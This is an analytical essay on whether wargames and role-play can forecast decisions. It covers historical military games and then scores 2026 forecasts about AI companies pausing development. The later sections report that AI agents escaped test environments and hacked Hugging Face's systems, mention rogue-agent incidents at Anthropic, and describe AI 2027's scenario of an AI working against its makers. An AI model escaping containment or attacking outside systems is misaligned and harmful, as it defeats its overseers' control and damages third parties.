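Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, spent much of their course playing war games. Of 136 strategic games, 127 were against Japan, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Wrong Conclusions*. In 1960 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, told the college that its officers had played out the war with Japan "in so many different ways" that nothing in it came as a surprise. Sea History (2020) reports that he excepted Japan's kamikaze attacks, and that he was trying to please his audience.

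The games' clearest success was exposing a bad plan. In the early games, the American fleet rushed from Hawaii to relieve the Philippines and fight one great battle. The officers playing Japan kept wearing it down on the way with submarines and torpedoes. In the 1933 game, only 46% of the battleships and 25% of the cruisers survived the crossing. The historian Norman Friedman, writing for the Hoover Institution, says comments on that game led the head of the Navy to revise the war plan. The United States later advanced from island to island, much as the new plan proposed.

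But that part of the war was the Navy's choice. The games matched it partly because officers who had rehearsed the plan later carried it out. According to another essay from the Hoover Institution, Nimitz's remark is part of a myth, and the college used games "not to predict the future, but to build the future".

Predicting Japan's choices was harder. Players in the games never seriously considered an opening attack on Hawaii, and they didn't foresee carrier battles such as Midway. Even the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Recapturing the Interwar Navy's Strategic Magic*, which praises the games, lists unrestricted submarine warfare and the atomic bomb among what they missed.

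Nimitz's claim is also weaker because the games played out the war in "so many different ways." If each of the 127 games had an independent 2% chance of resembling some later event, there would be a 92% chance that at least one did. An officer could remember the right game afterwards without having been able to pick it out beforehand.

### Bombing North Vietnam

The Pentagon's SIGMA games, which ran from 1962 to 1967, are arguably a better example of wargames predicting a war. Players included the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the head of the Air Force, Curtis LeMay. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that game after game ended with American bombing failing to break North Vietnam and the United States stuck in a long war. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) reports that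 in a 1964 game, General Earle Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam, and his team responded to the bombing by sending more troops south.

Sustained bombing began in March 1965, and North Vietnam did send more troops. According to the Hoover Institution (2024), the games had also indicated that the United States might need 500,000 troops, about the number it had in South Vietnam by the end of 1967.

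Some officials took the warning seriously before the war escalated. George Ball, a State Department official, wrote to the secretary of state in 1964 to ask why the government was considering bombing when a recent game had shown that it wouldn't work. LeMay and Bundy thought the games were biased against air power. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to President Johnson, but Kempster reports that Johnson probably read the study that included the 1964 game.

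The players may not deserve the credit. The committee behind that study had doubted from the start that bombing would work, so its members might have made the same forecast without a game. The Hoover Institution also says the games predicted the dates when the bombing would begin and US Marines would land at Da Nang. But Poole and Andrade (2013) show in *Chairmen in Crisis* that the military had a detailed plan for bombing North Vietnam by 30 March 1964, a week before that April's game. Johnson had also told his commanders that basic decisions must wait until after the November election, so a well-informed official could have guessed early 1965 without a game.

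The games also included events that never happened. In one scenario, North Vietnam's leader, Ho Chi Minh, goes to New York and shows the UN General Assembly photographs of bombing victims.

SIGMA is therefore good evidence that an American general could predict Hanoi's response to bombing. It is weaker evidence on whether stand-ins can predict Washington, because several players were senior members of the US government.

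### Iraq before the invasion of Kuwait

In July 1990, US Central Command, which plans American operations in the Middle East, held an exercise called Internal Look. The scenario began with Iraq invading Saudi Arabia. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August.

The planners had written Iraq's invasion into the scenario, so this remarkable coincidence did not come from a player's decision. Their commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, told the Academy of Achievement that it was "a lucky guess, maybe", and that they had looked for the worst thing the most dangerous army in the region could do.

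Just before the invasion, Schwarzkopf also predicted that Iraq would stop at Kuwait's oil fields, but it took the whole country, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Instant Thunder* recounts. Iraq never attempted the conquest of Saudi Arabia that his staff had rehearsed.

The exercise was still useful. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert*, an Army study, reports that the first troops sent to Saudi Arabia relied on the exercise's planning figures. But figures for one operation can be badly wrong for another. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) describes an Army estimate of about 40,000 total losses, which probably came from pre-crisis plans for defending Saudi Arabia. The fighting killed or wounded fewer than 1,000 Americans.

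### Two endings to one exercise

Millennium Challenge 2002 combined computer simulation with live manoeuvres to test new American ideas about warfare. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy force. According to OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail*, he used patrol boats and converted civilian craft to strike first at 16 American ships entering the Persian Gulf. In the popular version, he sent orders by motorcycle to avoid interception and sank most of the fleet with cruise missiles, but Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018) treats this version sceptically.

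The organisers then reset the exercise and restricted what the enemy could do. The *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) warned that such limits could affect how the military judged the ideas it was testing. A military spokesman nevertheless said the exercise had validated all the main ideas, according to the encyclopedia article *Millennium Challenge 2002*.

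So people can cite the same exercise for opposite forecasts, pointing either to the sunken fleet as a warning about small boats or to the American victory that followed as support for the new ideas.

The United States assembled a large fleet in the Gulf to invade Iraq seven months after the game, and Iraq didn't strike first. In January 2008, after Iranian speedboats approached American warships, the *New York Times* ran a headline saying the encounter echoed the game, although nobody had fired a shot. A game that sets no deadline and names no enemy can be matched to an event years later. Van Riper showed what a resourceful American general would do with an enemy's weapons, which is valuable for finding weaknesses, but he didn't show whether an Iraqi or Iranian commander would do the same.

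### Counting the misses

People retell games more often when the outcomes resemble later events. Suppose an army runs 200 exercises and 10 of them happen to resemble later events. If historians write about all 10 hits but only two of the 190 misses, readers will see a success rate of 83% when the true rate is 5%.

Organisations also have reasons to choose which games to remember. Jon Scott Logel, of the Naval War College's war gaming department, writes for the Hoover Institution that descriptions of the Newport games have changed to suit whoever was promoting wargames at the time. Bias can also affect how games are used before the event. Japanese officers between the wars used games as evidence for plans their leaders already favoured, according to CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*.

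The four cases can't give a hit rate for wargames because the number of attempts is unknown. Only SIGMA involved a prediction about a rival's choice that officials cited beforehand and that then came true.

### Leaders and ordinary people

Experiments can compare leaders with their stand-ins more systematically. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected studies in which researchers ran the same experiment on political elites and ordinary citizens. Each study changed some fact in a scenario and measured how much the answers changed. The two groups' reactions differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons, or 12%. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, found that this result held in many further checks.

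Elites and the public differ in their political attitudes, but Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) quotes Kertzer's conclusion that many of these gaps come from who the elites are rather than from their expertise. If so, an organiser might do better to match players to leaders by age, education and background than to insist on recruiting a retired general. In five experiments, the political scientist Curtis Bram similarly found that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were about equally willing to entrench their own party's power.

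This is encouraging for role-play, but Kertzer's result is about *changes* in people's answers. Suppose news of an accident makes both leaders and students 15 percentage points more likely to favour a pause in AI training. The leaders might go from 10% to 25% and the students from 50% to 65%. A role-play with the students would correctly show how much the accident matters but greatly overestimate the chance of a pause. So stand-ins are more trustworthy for comparing two versions of a scenario than for estimating how likely a decision is.

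Leaders are hard to recruit, and small samples can also hide real differences between leaders and stand-ins. In a yes-or-no experiment with 100 leaders and 1,000 citizens, the groups' reactions would have to differ by almost 30 percentage points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The leaders in these experiments were also answering hypothetical questions, so the results can't show whether a leader who says "pause" to a researcher would say it to investors.

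Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied declassified records of Cold War games about nuclear war in which senior US officials took part. The players chose not to launch nuclear attacks. They feared retaliation, but they also worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

Ludvik (2019) points out in *Article Review 120* that real American leaders haven't used nuclear weapons since 1945 either. The match is reassuring but proves little, because always predicting "no nuclear use" would have been right too. The players' reasons may be more informative. Some of Pauly's players had reasons other than fear of retaliation for not using nuclear weapons. A forecaster who thought that fear was the only restraint would expect leaders to use them against a country that has none.

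Pauly chose games with officials because the public doesn't decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons* notes that recent research had cast doubt on whether ordinary Americans reject their use. This difference between officials and the public seems to conflict with Kertzer's findings, but officials in a game deliberate together and face an opponent who responds, while people in a survey answer alone. Researchers would have to put both groups through the same game to find out whether rank or format explains the difference.

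Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues had 580 people play out a crisis between nuclear powers for *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. They varied whether teams knew that their own nuclear command system was vulnerable to hacking, and whether they could hack the other side's. Fear of being hacked didn't push players to use nuclear weapons first, but the ability to hack the enemy made them more aggressive. Stand-ins are most useful for comparisons like this, because the finding applies to leaders as long as they react in the same direction as the players. A forecaster could use the same design to test whether an AI company becomes bolder when it believes it can see its rival's plans.

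### Americans playing Beijing

The historian Richard Frank, quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute, writes that American officers at Newport expected the Japanese to wait in the western Pacific for the American fleet and considered this the "correct" thing to do. The officers had worked out what a sensible navy would do by their own standards and assumed that Japan would agree.

Stereotypes probably made it harder to imagine Japan acting differently. In 1915 Lyman Cotton, who had just served as naval attaché in Tokyo, told the college that the Japanese lacked initiative and originality. Another former attaché was still praising Cotton's judgement there in 1939. An officer who shared Cotton's view would have had trouble playing Japan as a country that would send six aircraft carriers across the Pacific, as it later did.

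Wheeler, by contrast, played Hanoi well, perhaps because he had to decide how much punishment North Vietnam would accept to win, and generals anywhere can recognise determination. The Newport players had to predict when and where Japan would attack, which depended more on its particular plans. This is only a guess from a few cases, but it suggests that an American playing Xi Jinping may be better at judging whether China would give up under pressure than at predicting what it would do next.

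Better information about the other side can help, if people believe it. In the mid-1960s, RAND researchers interviewed nearly 150 captured Viet Cong fighters and some defectors, and concluded that the enemy was highly motivated. The author Mai Elliott told a Hoover Institution audience that a senior Pentagon official couldn't believe these findings. The organiser of an AI game could likewise base the Chinese roles on interviews with former officials and engineers.

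Organisers could test whether China's cooperative behaviour in Intelligence Rising reflected Western assumptions by running the same game with American and Chinese teams and having each team play both countries. If, for example, Chinese players had China accept inspections in 20% of games and American players did so in 60%, the American figure would mainly reflect the Americans' own beliefs. Even then, Chinese academics who play the game aren't China's leaders, and some may avoid moves that would embarrass their government in front of foreigners.

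A language model playing Beijing has a similar problem, since it has learned about Chinese leaders largely from what other people wrote about them.

### Outsiders playing Sam Altman

Kertzer's evidence is about political elites, and nothing similar seems to exist for the heads of AI companies. A stand-in may reason just as a chief executive would and still get the decision wrong, because the chief executive knows things the stand-in doesn't, such as how long the company's money will last, which contracts for computing power it can't cancel and which board members want a new chief executive. This was less of a problem for a general playing Hanoi, who could at least observe the war.

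An analyst can test how much a missing fact matters by giving different versions of it to different groups of players. Suppose 10 groups learn that company B can survive for three years without new investment, and B matches a rival's pause in six of their games. Another 10 groups learn that B has enough money for six months, and it matches the pause in two. If the analyst thinks the two situations are equally likely, the forecast is 40%. Because the results differ so much, studying B's accounts may improve the forecast more than finding better players would.

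Internal politics are harder to put in a briefing. Former employees know the people involved, but they may have left because they disagreed with them. Executives at rival companies have met many of the same investors and hired from the same small group of researchers. Contact Energy's managers had this kind of knowledge, and they predicted what their competitors would do by role-playing them. AI executives could try the same, but their view of a competitor may be as distorted as a government's view of its enemy.

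### Exploring or predicting?

Many professional wargamers would say that games shouldn't be evaluated by comparing them with events. Logel writes that gaming "is not predictive, but rather it is illuminating", and thinks the Newport games succeeded by teaching officers to make decisions under uncertainty. Schneider told the Hoover audience not to judge a game by whether it predicted the future. She values games for what they reveal about players' reasoning and beliefs. RAND's Girven takes a similar view of his AGI exercises.

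Green and Armstrong disagree. They treat the role-players' decision as a forecast and score it. *To War or Not to War* (2024), the Hoover Institution's announcement of the event where Schneider spoke, likewise calls the SIGMA games "a chillingly accurate forecast".

Schneider and Logel are right that training officials for a crisis can be worthwhile even if the crisis never comes. But their defence doesn't work when somebody uses a game to choose a policy. Ball thought the 1964 game was a reason not to bomb, which makes sense only if it was evidence of what Hanoi would really do. If a president concludes from a game that China would match an American pause, the president is relying on a forecast, even if the organisers don't call it one.

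### Sealing the results

Organisers could settle much of this argument by recording their results before the real decision. They would choose an upcoming decision, such as how Beijing will respond to a new chip rule, and write down the possible outcomes and a deadline. Every player would first give an unaided forecast, so that the organisers could check whether the game improved on it. Students, former officials and players from the country concerned would then play the same game separately.

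The organisers would lodge every result with an outside body, including the uninteresting ones. A government that wanted to keep its results secret could publish a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone altered the file later, its hash would change. After the deadline, the outside body would score all the forecasts and compare them with the base rate.

Leaders would have to decide before seeing the results, because a warning they heed can't come true. We can check SIGMA's forecast about bombing only because Washington went ahead and bombed.

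If games predicted decisions correctly 60% of the time and unaided forecasts 30%, about 40 decisions would probably be enough to show that games help. If officials were right 60% of the time and students 50%, it would take nearly 400 decisions to have the same chance of showing that officials make better players.

Historians could start sooner with the archives. The Hoover Institution holds original documents from six SIGMA games, and records of more than 300 interwar games survive at Newport. One group could list every prediction in a random sample of these records, and a second group could grade them. The grading would still happen after the event, but it would give forgotten failures the same weight as Ball's warning.

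## Published forecasts against what companies and governments did

Several people had published dated predictions about how AI companies and governments would behave, and by December 2026 some were old enough to check. Nobody appears to have sealed a set of forecasts before that year's big decisions.

### The decisions of 2026

In February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In June the US government forced the company to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that fear of cyberattacks pushed the Trump administration to improvise regulation twice that summer, first over those models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The administration still publicly championed deregulation at the time.

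In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Late that month, 1,171 employees of frontier developers asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Within weeks, two companies had partly done so. On 7 August OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

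Around the start of September, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Four days earlier, it had said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its own safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). A rival relying on Anthropic's public statements in mid-August would probably have assumed that Anthropic was training at full speed.

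Neither company left the race. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after disclosing its pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

On 12 September Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. Within hours Sam Altman agreed, and promised to match Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that two days later President Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy", and that by 17 September neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the idea. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* backed slowing frontier AI development through joint action by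 the labs and government measures, and promised detailed proposals soon.

OpenAI paused training again from 20 September to 1 October, after its agents escaped once more despite the security upgrades it had made following the Hugging Face attack (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. That month the White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

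Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after a record $81 billion share sale. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The US government also tightened controls on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in November, too recently for anyone to score a forecast of China's response.

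### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would start an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He extended trends in computing power and algorithms to argue that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He drew on the Manhattan Project to argue that the government wouldn't leave something so powerful to start-ups.

The government had no such project by mid-2026. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded the prediction "open" because its deadline hadn't passed. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* adds that the leading labs hadn't merged voluntarily and Congress hadn't provided trillions of dollars, both of which Aschenbrenner had recommended.

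Aschenbrenner's forecast may be hard to grade even in 2028. Companies already submit their models for voluntary federal review, and the government has forced one company to withdraw two models. If officials keep gaining influence, his supporters could call the result a government project, while his critics could reply that companies still decide what to train. A clearer question would be whether the government will own or direct the training of a frontier model by the end of 2028.

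Aschenbrenner also expected big technology companies to be willing to invest many hundreds of billions of dollars each, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). The scorecard found that investment had exceeded his projections. He also warned that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but nobody can score the warning, because a company might not know that a spy had copied its secrets.

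The scorecard marked only one prediction wrong. Aschenbrenner had expected open models, which anyone can download, to fall behind as American companies kept their methods secret. But by mid-2026 the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were about three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. One reader objected that the prediction wasn't clearly wrong, because investors were still paying for the leaders' advantage. The scorecard's author partly agreed, and promised to change the grade to "open" if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

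This forecasting error also weakens the case for a government project. If a rival can download a nearly equal model a few months later, guarding an American one delays access to the technology but doesn't prevent it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang offered a different picture in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They reasoned as follows:

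1. A state that built superintelligence first could overpower its rivals, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals would therefore see an all-out attempt as a threat to their survival.
3. They could stop the attempt fairly easily, by hacking the project or, as a last resort, attacking its data centres.
4. Each state would know this and hold back.

They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the position of the leading AI powers. Fudenberg and Koh cite the work for outlining how threats of sabotage might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Root's game-theory model is more pessimistic, since both countries carry out sabotage in its equilibrium.

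The third step is the weakest. A nuclear power can retaliate after an enemy attacks, but a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds, and so must know how close the rival is. Sarah Kreps has pointed out that outsiders struggle to judge this. If the rival keeps copies of its model elsewhere, destroying one data centre would only delay it. The rival may also respond with force. In RAND's exercises, players who blamed China for a cyberattack on Los Angeles considered it an act of war.

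Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that deterrence doesn't require certainty. A government may hold back if it thinks an all-out project has even a moderate chance of provoking an attack. This answer is plausible, but it makes the theory very hard to test. If no state attacks a rival's AI project, the threat may have worked, nobody may have been willing to attack, or no project may have looked dangerous enough. Even an attack would not disprove the theory, because supporters could say the victim had ignored the warning. Karl Mueller's point about covert sabotage also applies here, since outsiders might mistake a successful attack for a technical failure.

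To make this a forecast, Hendrycks and his co-authors would need to say what they expect to happen, for example that by a certain date a government will publicly threaten to disable a rival's training run, and that the rival will then scale back the run.

### *AI 2027* and its authors' grades

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already written a story about AI in the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader who didn't check the date could have mistaken that story for a garbled but basically reasonable history, although the blog's author also worked on *AI 2027*.

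In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantitative prediction, the forecasters estimated the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the pace they had predicted. They put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The mean of the individual estimates was 75% and the median was 84%, but the forecasters preferred the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less central than what AI could do.

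Most of the graded predictions in *AI 2027* were about technology. One that bears more directly on competition was that its fictional top company, OpenBrain, would be three to nine months ahead of other developers. The real lead among the top US companies was between zero and two months.

A six-week pause would use up between 15% and 46% of a lead of three to nine months, but about 70% of a two-month lead, and a company with no lead would fall behind. Knowing in 2025 how close the real companies were would have given a forecaster more reason to expect them not to pause.

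*AI 2027* includes a decision about whether to slow down, but sets it in late 2027. Evidence emerges that OpenBrain's newest AI is working against its makers, and a committee of executives and officials has to choose whether to keep going. The story has two endings, one for each choice. They help readers think about what is at stake, but *AI 2027* can't be credited with a correct forecast just because one of them resembles what happens.

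### Eleven forecasts

The table adds four claims. Two are patterns that Intelligence Rising's facilitators reported from their games. They didn't call these patterns forecasts, but a reader could have used them that way. In a comment on the staff statement, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Gan's model predicts that the White House accord won't slow the race.

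| Source and date | Method | Forecast | Situation in December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Trends and historical analogy | US government starts an AGI project by 2027–28 | No project announced | Not yet due |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Trends | Companies make enormous investments in AI | Investment ran ahead of the forecast | Right |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Trends and judgement | Open models fall behind | Chinese open models were months behind | Wrong, but disputed |
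| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Judgement | Key AGI secrets leak to China by June 2026 | Outsiders can't tell | Can't be scored |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025 | Deterrence theory and nuclear analogy | Threats of sabotage restrain AI projects | Several explanations fit | Too vague |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Scenario drawing on tabletop exercises | Top company leads by 3–9 months in late 2025 | The lead was 0–2 months | Wrong |
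| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Scenario drawing on tabletop exercises | A committee chooses between racing and slowing in late 2027 | Companies have already slowed briefly | Not yet due; both endings published |
| Intelligence Rising, games from 2020 to 2024 | Wargame | Companies race while urging governments to act on safety | They did both | Right, but easy |
| Intelligence Rising, games from 2020 to 2024 | Wargame | Companies don't delay deployment over safety | OpenAI delayed Astra | Wrong, if it applies to today's models |
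| Gao, July 2026 | Unaided judgement | No company will stop alone | Two paused some training | Depends on "stop" |
| Gan, late 2026 | Game theory | The White House accord won't slow the race | In force for about two months | Too early |

Only six of the eleven forecasts can be scored, and the score for one of them depends on what Gao meant by "stop". Gao was right if it meant halting all development, because no company did that, but was proved wrong within three weeks if it included pausing major training runs.

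Most of the clear grades are also weak evidence of how well forecasters can predict rivals' choices, because the forecasts described trends that had already begun. Investment was already growing fast when Aschenbrenner wrote. Executives were already asking governments for regulation while building more powerful models when Intelligence Rising's facilitators stopped collecting data from their games.

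### Did any method expect both racing and restraint?

None of the forecasts in the table gave a date and a probability for a pause, but some methods allowed for the mixture of racing and restraint that followed.

Fudenberg and Koh's model allows either racing or pacing at a moderate level of danger. But they dated their paper 24 September 2026 and opened it with Amodei's essay, so they already knew that companies were considering restraint. The model also fits the outcome better than it fits the events that led to it. Firms in the model slow down because each expects the other to respond, but Anthropic hadn't disclosed its summer pause when OpenAI made its decision. The companies seem to have been dealing separately with similar problems.

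In the older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader is reckless when enmity is at its maximum and everyone knows the race is close. In 2026 the leading companies were very close, yet two of them paused for two weeks. This is only slight evidence against using the model to forecast ordinary training decisions, because a two-week pause is a small concession.

Intelligence Rising's games were fairly accurate about racing and about governments reacting late, but poor at predicting delays, perhaps because the facilitator asked about delaying only when a team had finished its most powerful system. OpenAI had a break-in to worry about long before that point. A game that included earlier, minor accidents might have produced more pauses. RAND expected crises to drive American AGI policy. The summer's improvised regulation seems to support that forecast, but the forecast was too broad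 to predict which companies the government would act against or what it would do.

No published role-play, bargaining model or language-model simulation seems to have produced a forecast of these decisions that anyone could score, so the accuracy of these methods on these decisions is unknown.

OpenAI's written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, would have been a better guide than most of the forecasts in the table. It required OpenAI to slow development of a model that might have critical hacking abilities until the right safeguards were in place. Someone who read it could have forecast that OpenAI would slow Astra if it failed to rule out such abilities. The same approach would have failed for Anthropic, which gave up its unilateral pause commitments in February and then paused anyway.

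Public comments were weaker evidence. When reporters asked Altman in July about deceleration, he rejected the word but said that companies needed to "pace" AI as it became more capable, according to *AI #179 Part 2*. Executives often make vague statements like this without changing what they do, so his comment would have justified raising the probability of a pause only a little.

### Why the companies slowed down

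A forecaster who knows why companies paused in 2026 has a better chance of predicting the next pause. The table lists what is publicly known about each slowdown.

| Slowdown | What came before it | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows Astra, 7 August | Tests of Astra's hacking ability | It couldn't rule out a critical threat |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, disclosed 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in and signs that Astra was dangerous | It needed time to secure and monitor its systems |
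| Anthropic pauses some training for several weeks, disclosed around 1 September | Two incidents reported in late July | The incidents |
| OpenAI pauses again, 20 September | Another escape by its agents | Its earlier security upgrades weren't enough |
| Anthropic delays its next model, announced 30 November | Its stock-market debut | It wanted higher standards of security and alignment |

Incidents best explain when the slowdowns happened. Three of the five came soon after AI agents had done something they weren't supposed to do. But Axios reports that every major AI lab had recently disclosed cyber incidents, and only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have paused. Either incidents aren't enough on their own to make a company pause, or other companies paused without telling anyone.

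**Fear of what a model could do** explains the Astra decision better. Astra took no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI slowed it because of test results. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model met the company's critical threshold. It still released Astra two days later, with stronger safeguards.

Government pressure could have made both companies more careful, since the government had just shown that it could force a developer to withdraw its models. But it doesn't explain OpenAI's second pause very well, because Trump had publicly rejected slowing down six days before it, and a company trying to please him would have kept training. OpenAI could still have feared that another escape would prompt regulators to intervene.

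Sceptics prefer **publicity** as the explanation. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and Nolan describes them as competing to look the most attentive to safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was winning the race. A company in the lead might well want everyone to slow down.

However, both companies disclosed their summer pauses only after starting them, which would be odd if they were seeking publicity. The precautions were also burdensome. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and said that securing its research had caused great cost and delays. Publicity may better explain what the companies disclosed than why they paused.

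Pressure from staff probably helped bring about the pauses. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Several of the company's safety leaders had already gone. Some people in the industry credited the staff statement for the pauses, but incidents had prompted the statement, and OpenAI says it began stopping risky work immediately after the Hugging Face break-in. The statement may have made the later pauses longer or easier to defend inside the company.

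Anthropic's November delay is the hardest to explain. Amodei said that no incident had caused it, and the company had already completed its share sale. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. That suggests investors didn't mind the delay, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose it. Outsiders also don't know when the company would otherwise have been ready to train the model. If its security work was behind schedule anyway, the delay might have slowed it very little.

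Anthropic was more cautious about a second self-imposed restriction. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. This fits the idea that a company will accept a mild restriction on its own but a stricter one only if its rivals have to follow it too.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If incidents matter most, the next pause should come soon after the next serious escape, even at a company that has just said it doesn't need to pause. If the companies were mainly trying to impress investors before selling shares, Anthropic should pause less often now that its sale is over. The November delay is evidence against the investor explanation, but a single decision isn't enough to rule it out.

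### Choosing forecasts after the event

Anyone who compiles a table of forecasts in December 2026 already knows that companies paused. They will look for earlier claims about pauses and may overlook hundreds of forecasts about things that never happened, such as mergers between rival labs. A hit rate calculated from such a table would therefore be a poor measure of forecasting accuracy.

The grader's choices can also change the result. Six of the eleven forecasts in the table can be scored, and two of those six are disputed. If both disputed forecasts count as wrong, two of the six were right (33%). If both count as right, four were (67%). Even an honest grader's opinion of Aschenbrenner could therefore raise or lower the score.

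The period a grader chooses matters just as much. Companies announced slowdowns in training in August, September and November 2026, but apparently not in July or October. Suppose one forecaster gave a 2% chance of such an announcement every month, and another always said 50%. From July to November, the first forecaster's Brier score would be 0.58 and the second's 0.25, where lower is better. If there were no other announcements in the 24 months to November 2026, their scores over those 24 months would be 0.12 and 0.25, which reverses the ranking. Neither forecaster predicted when companies would announce slowdowns. A person who started at 2% and moved to 40% after the August announcement would have scored 0.37 over the five months, better than the forecaster who stayed at 2%.

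The State of AI Report avoids some of these problems because its writers publish about ten predictions each year and grade all of them in the next report, so they can't leave out the misses. Of the 69 predictions they made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partly correct prediction counts as half. The writers choose their own questions and grade themselves, so these rates may overstate their accuracy. Most published forecasts about the AI race have no such record. According to the scorecard of Aschenbrenner's predictions, the most concrete claims are the easiest to grade, so grading leaves out many of the strategic ones.

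Hindsight also makes the pauses look more predictable than they were. At the end of July 2026, an analyst had good reasons to expect none. Anthropic had given up its unilateral commitments, both leading companies were preparing to sell shares, and more than a thousand industry employees had just warned that competition discouraged anyone from slowing alone. But the analyst also knew about the Hugging Face break-in and could have read OpenAI's safety policy. A forecast of 20% or 30% for a pause in August would have been reasonable, even though OpenAI then announced one.

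Graders can still set the rules for forecasts that aren't yet due, such as what would count as a government AGI project by the end of 2028, and whether a decision to slow down in late 2027 must involve officials to match *AI 2027*. Anthropic's delay offers an earlier test. Amodei said the company would begin training its next model in January unless it needed more time, so forecasters could state by the end of December how likely Anthropic is to announce a further delay before 1 March 2027.
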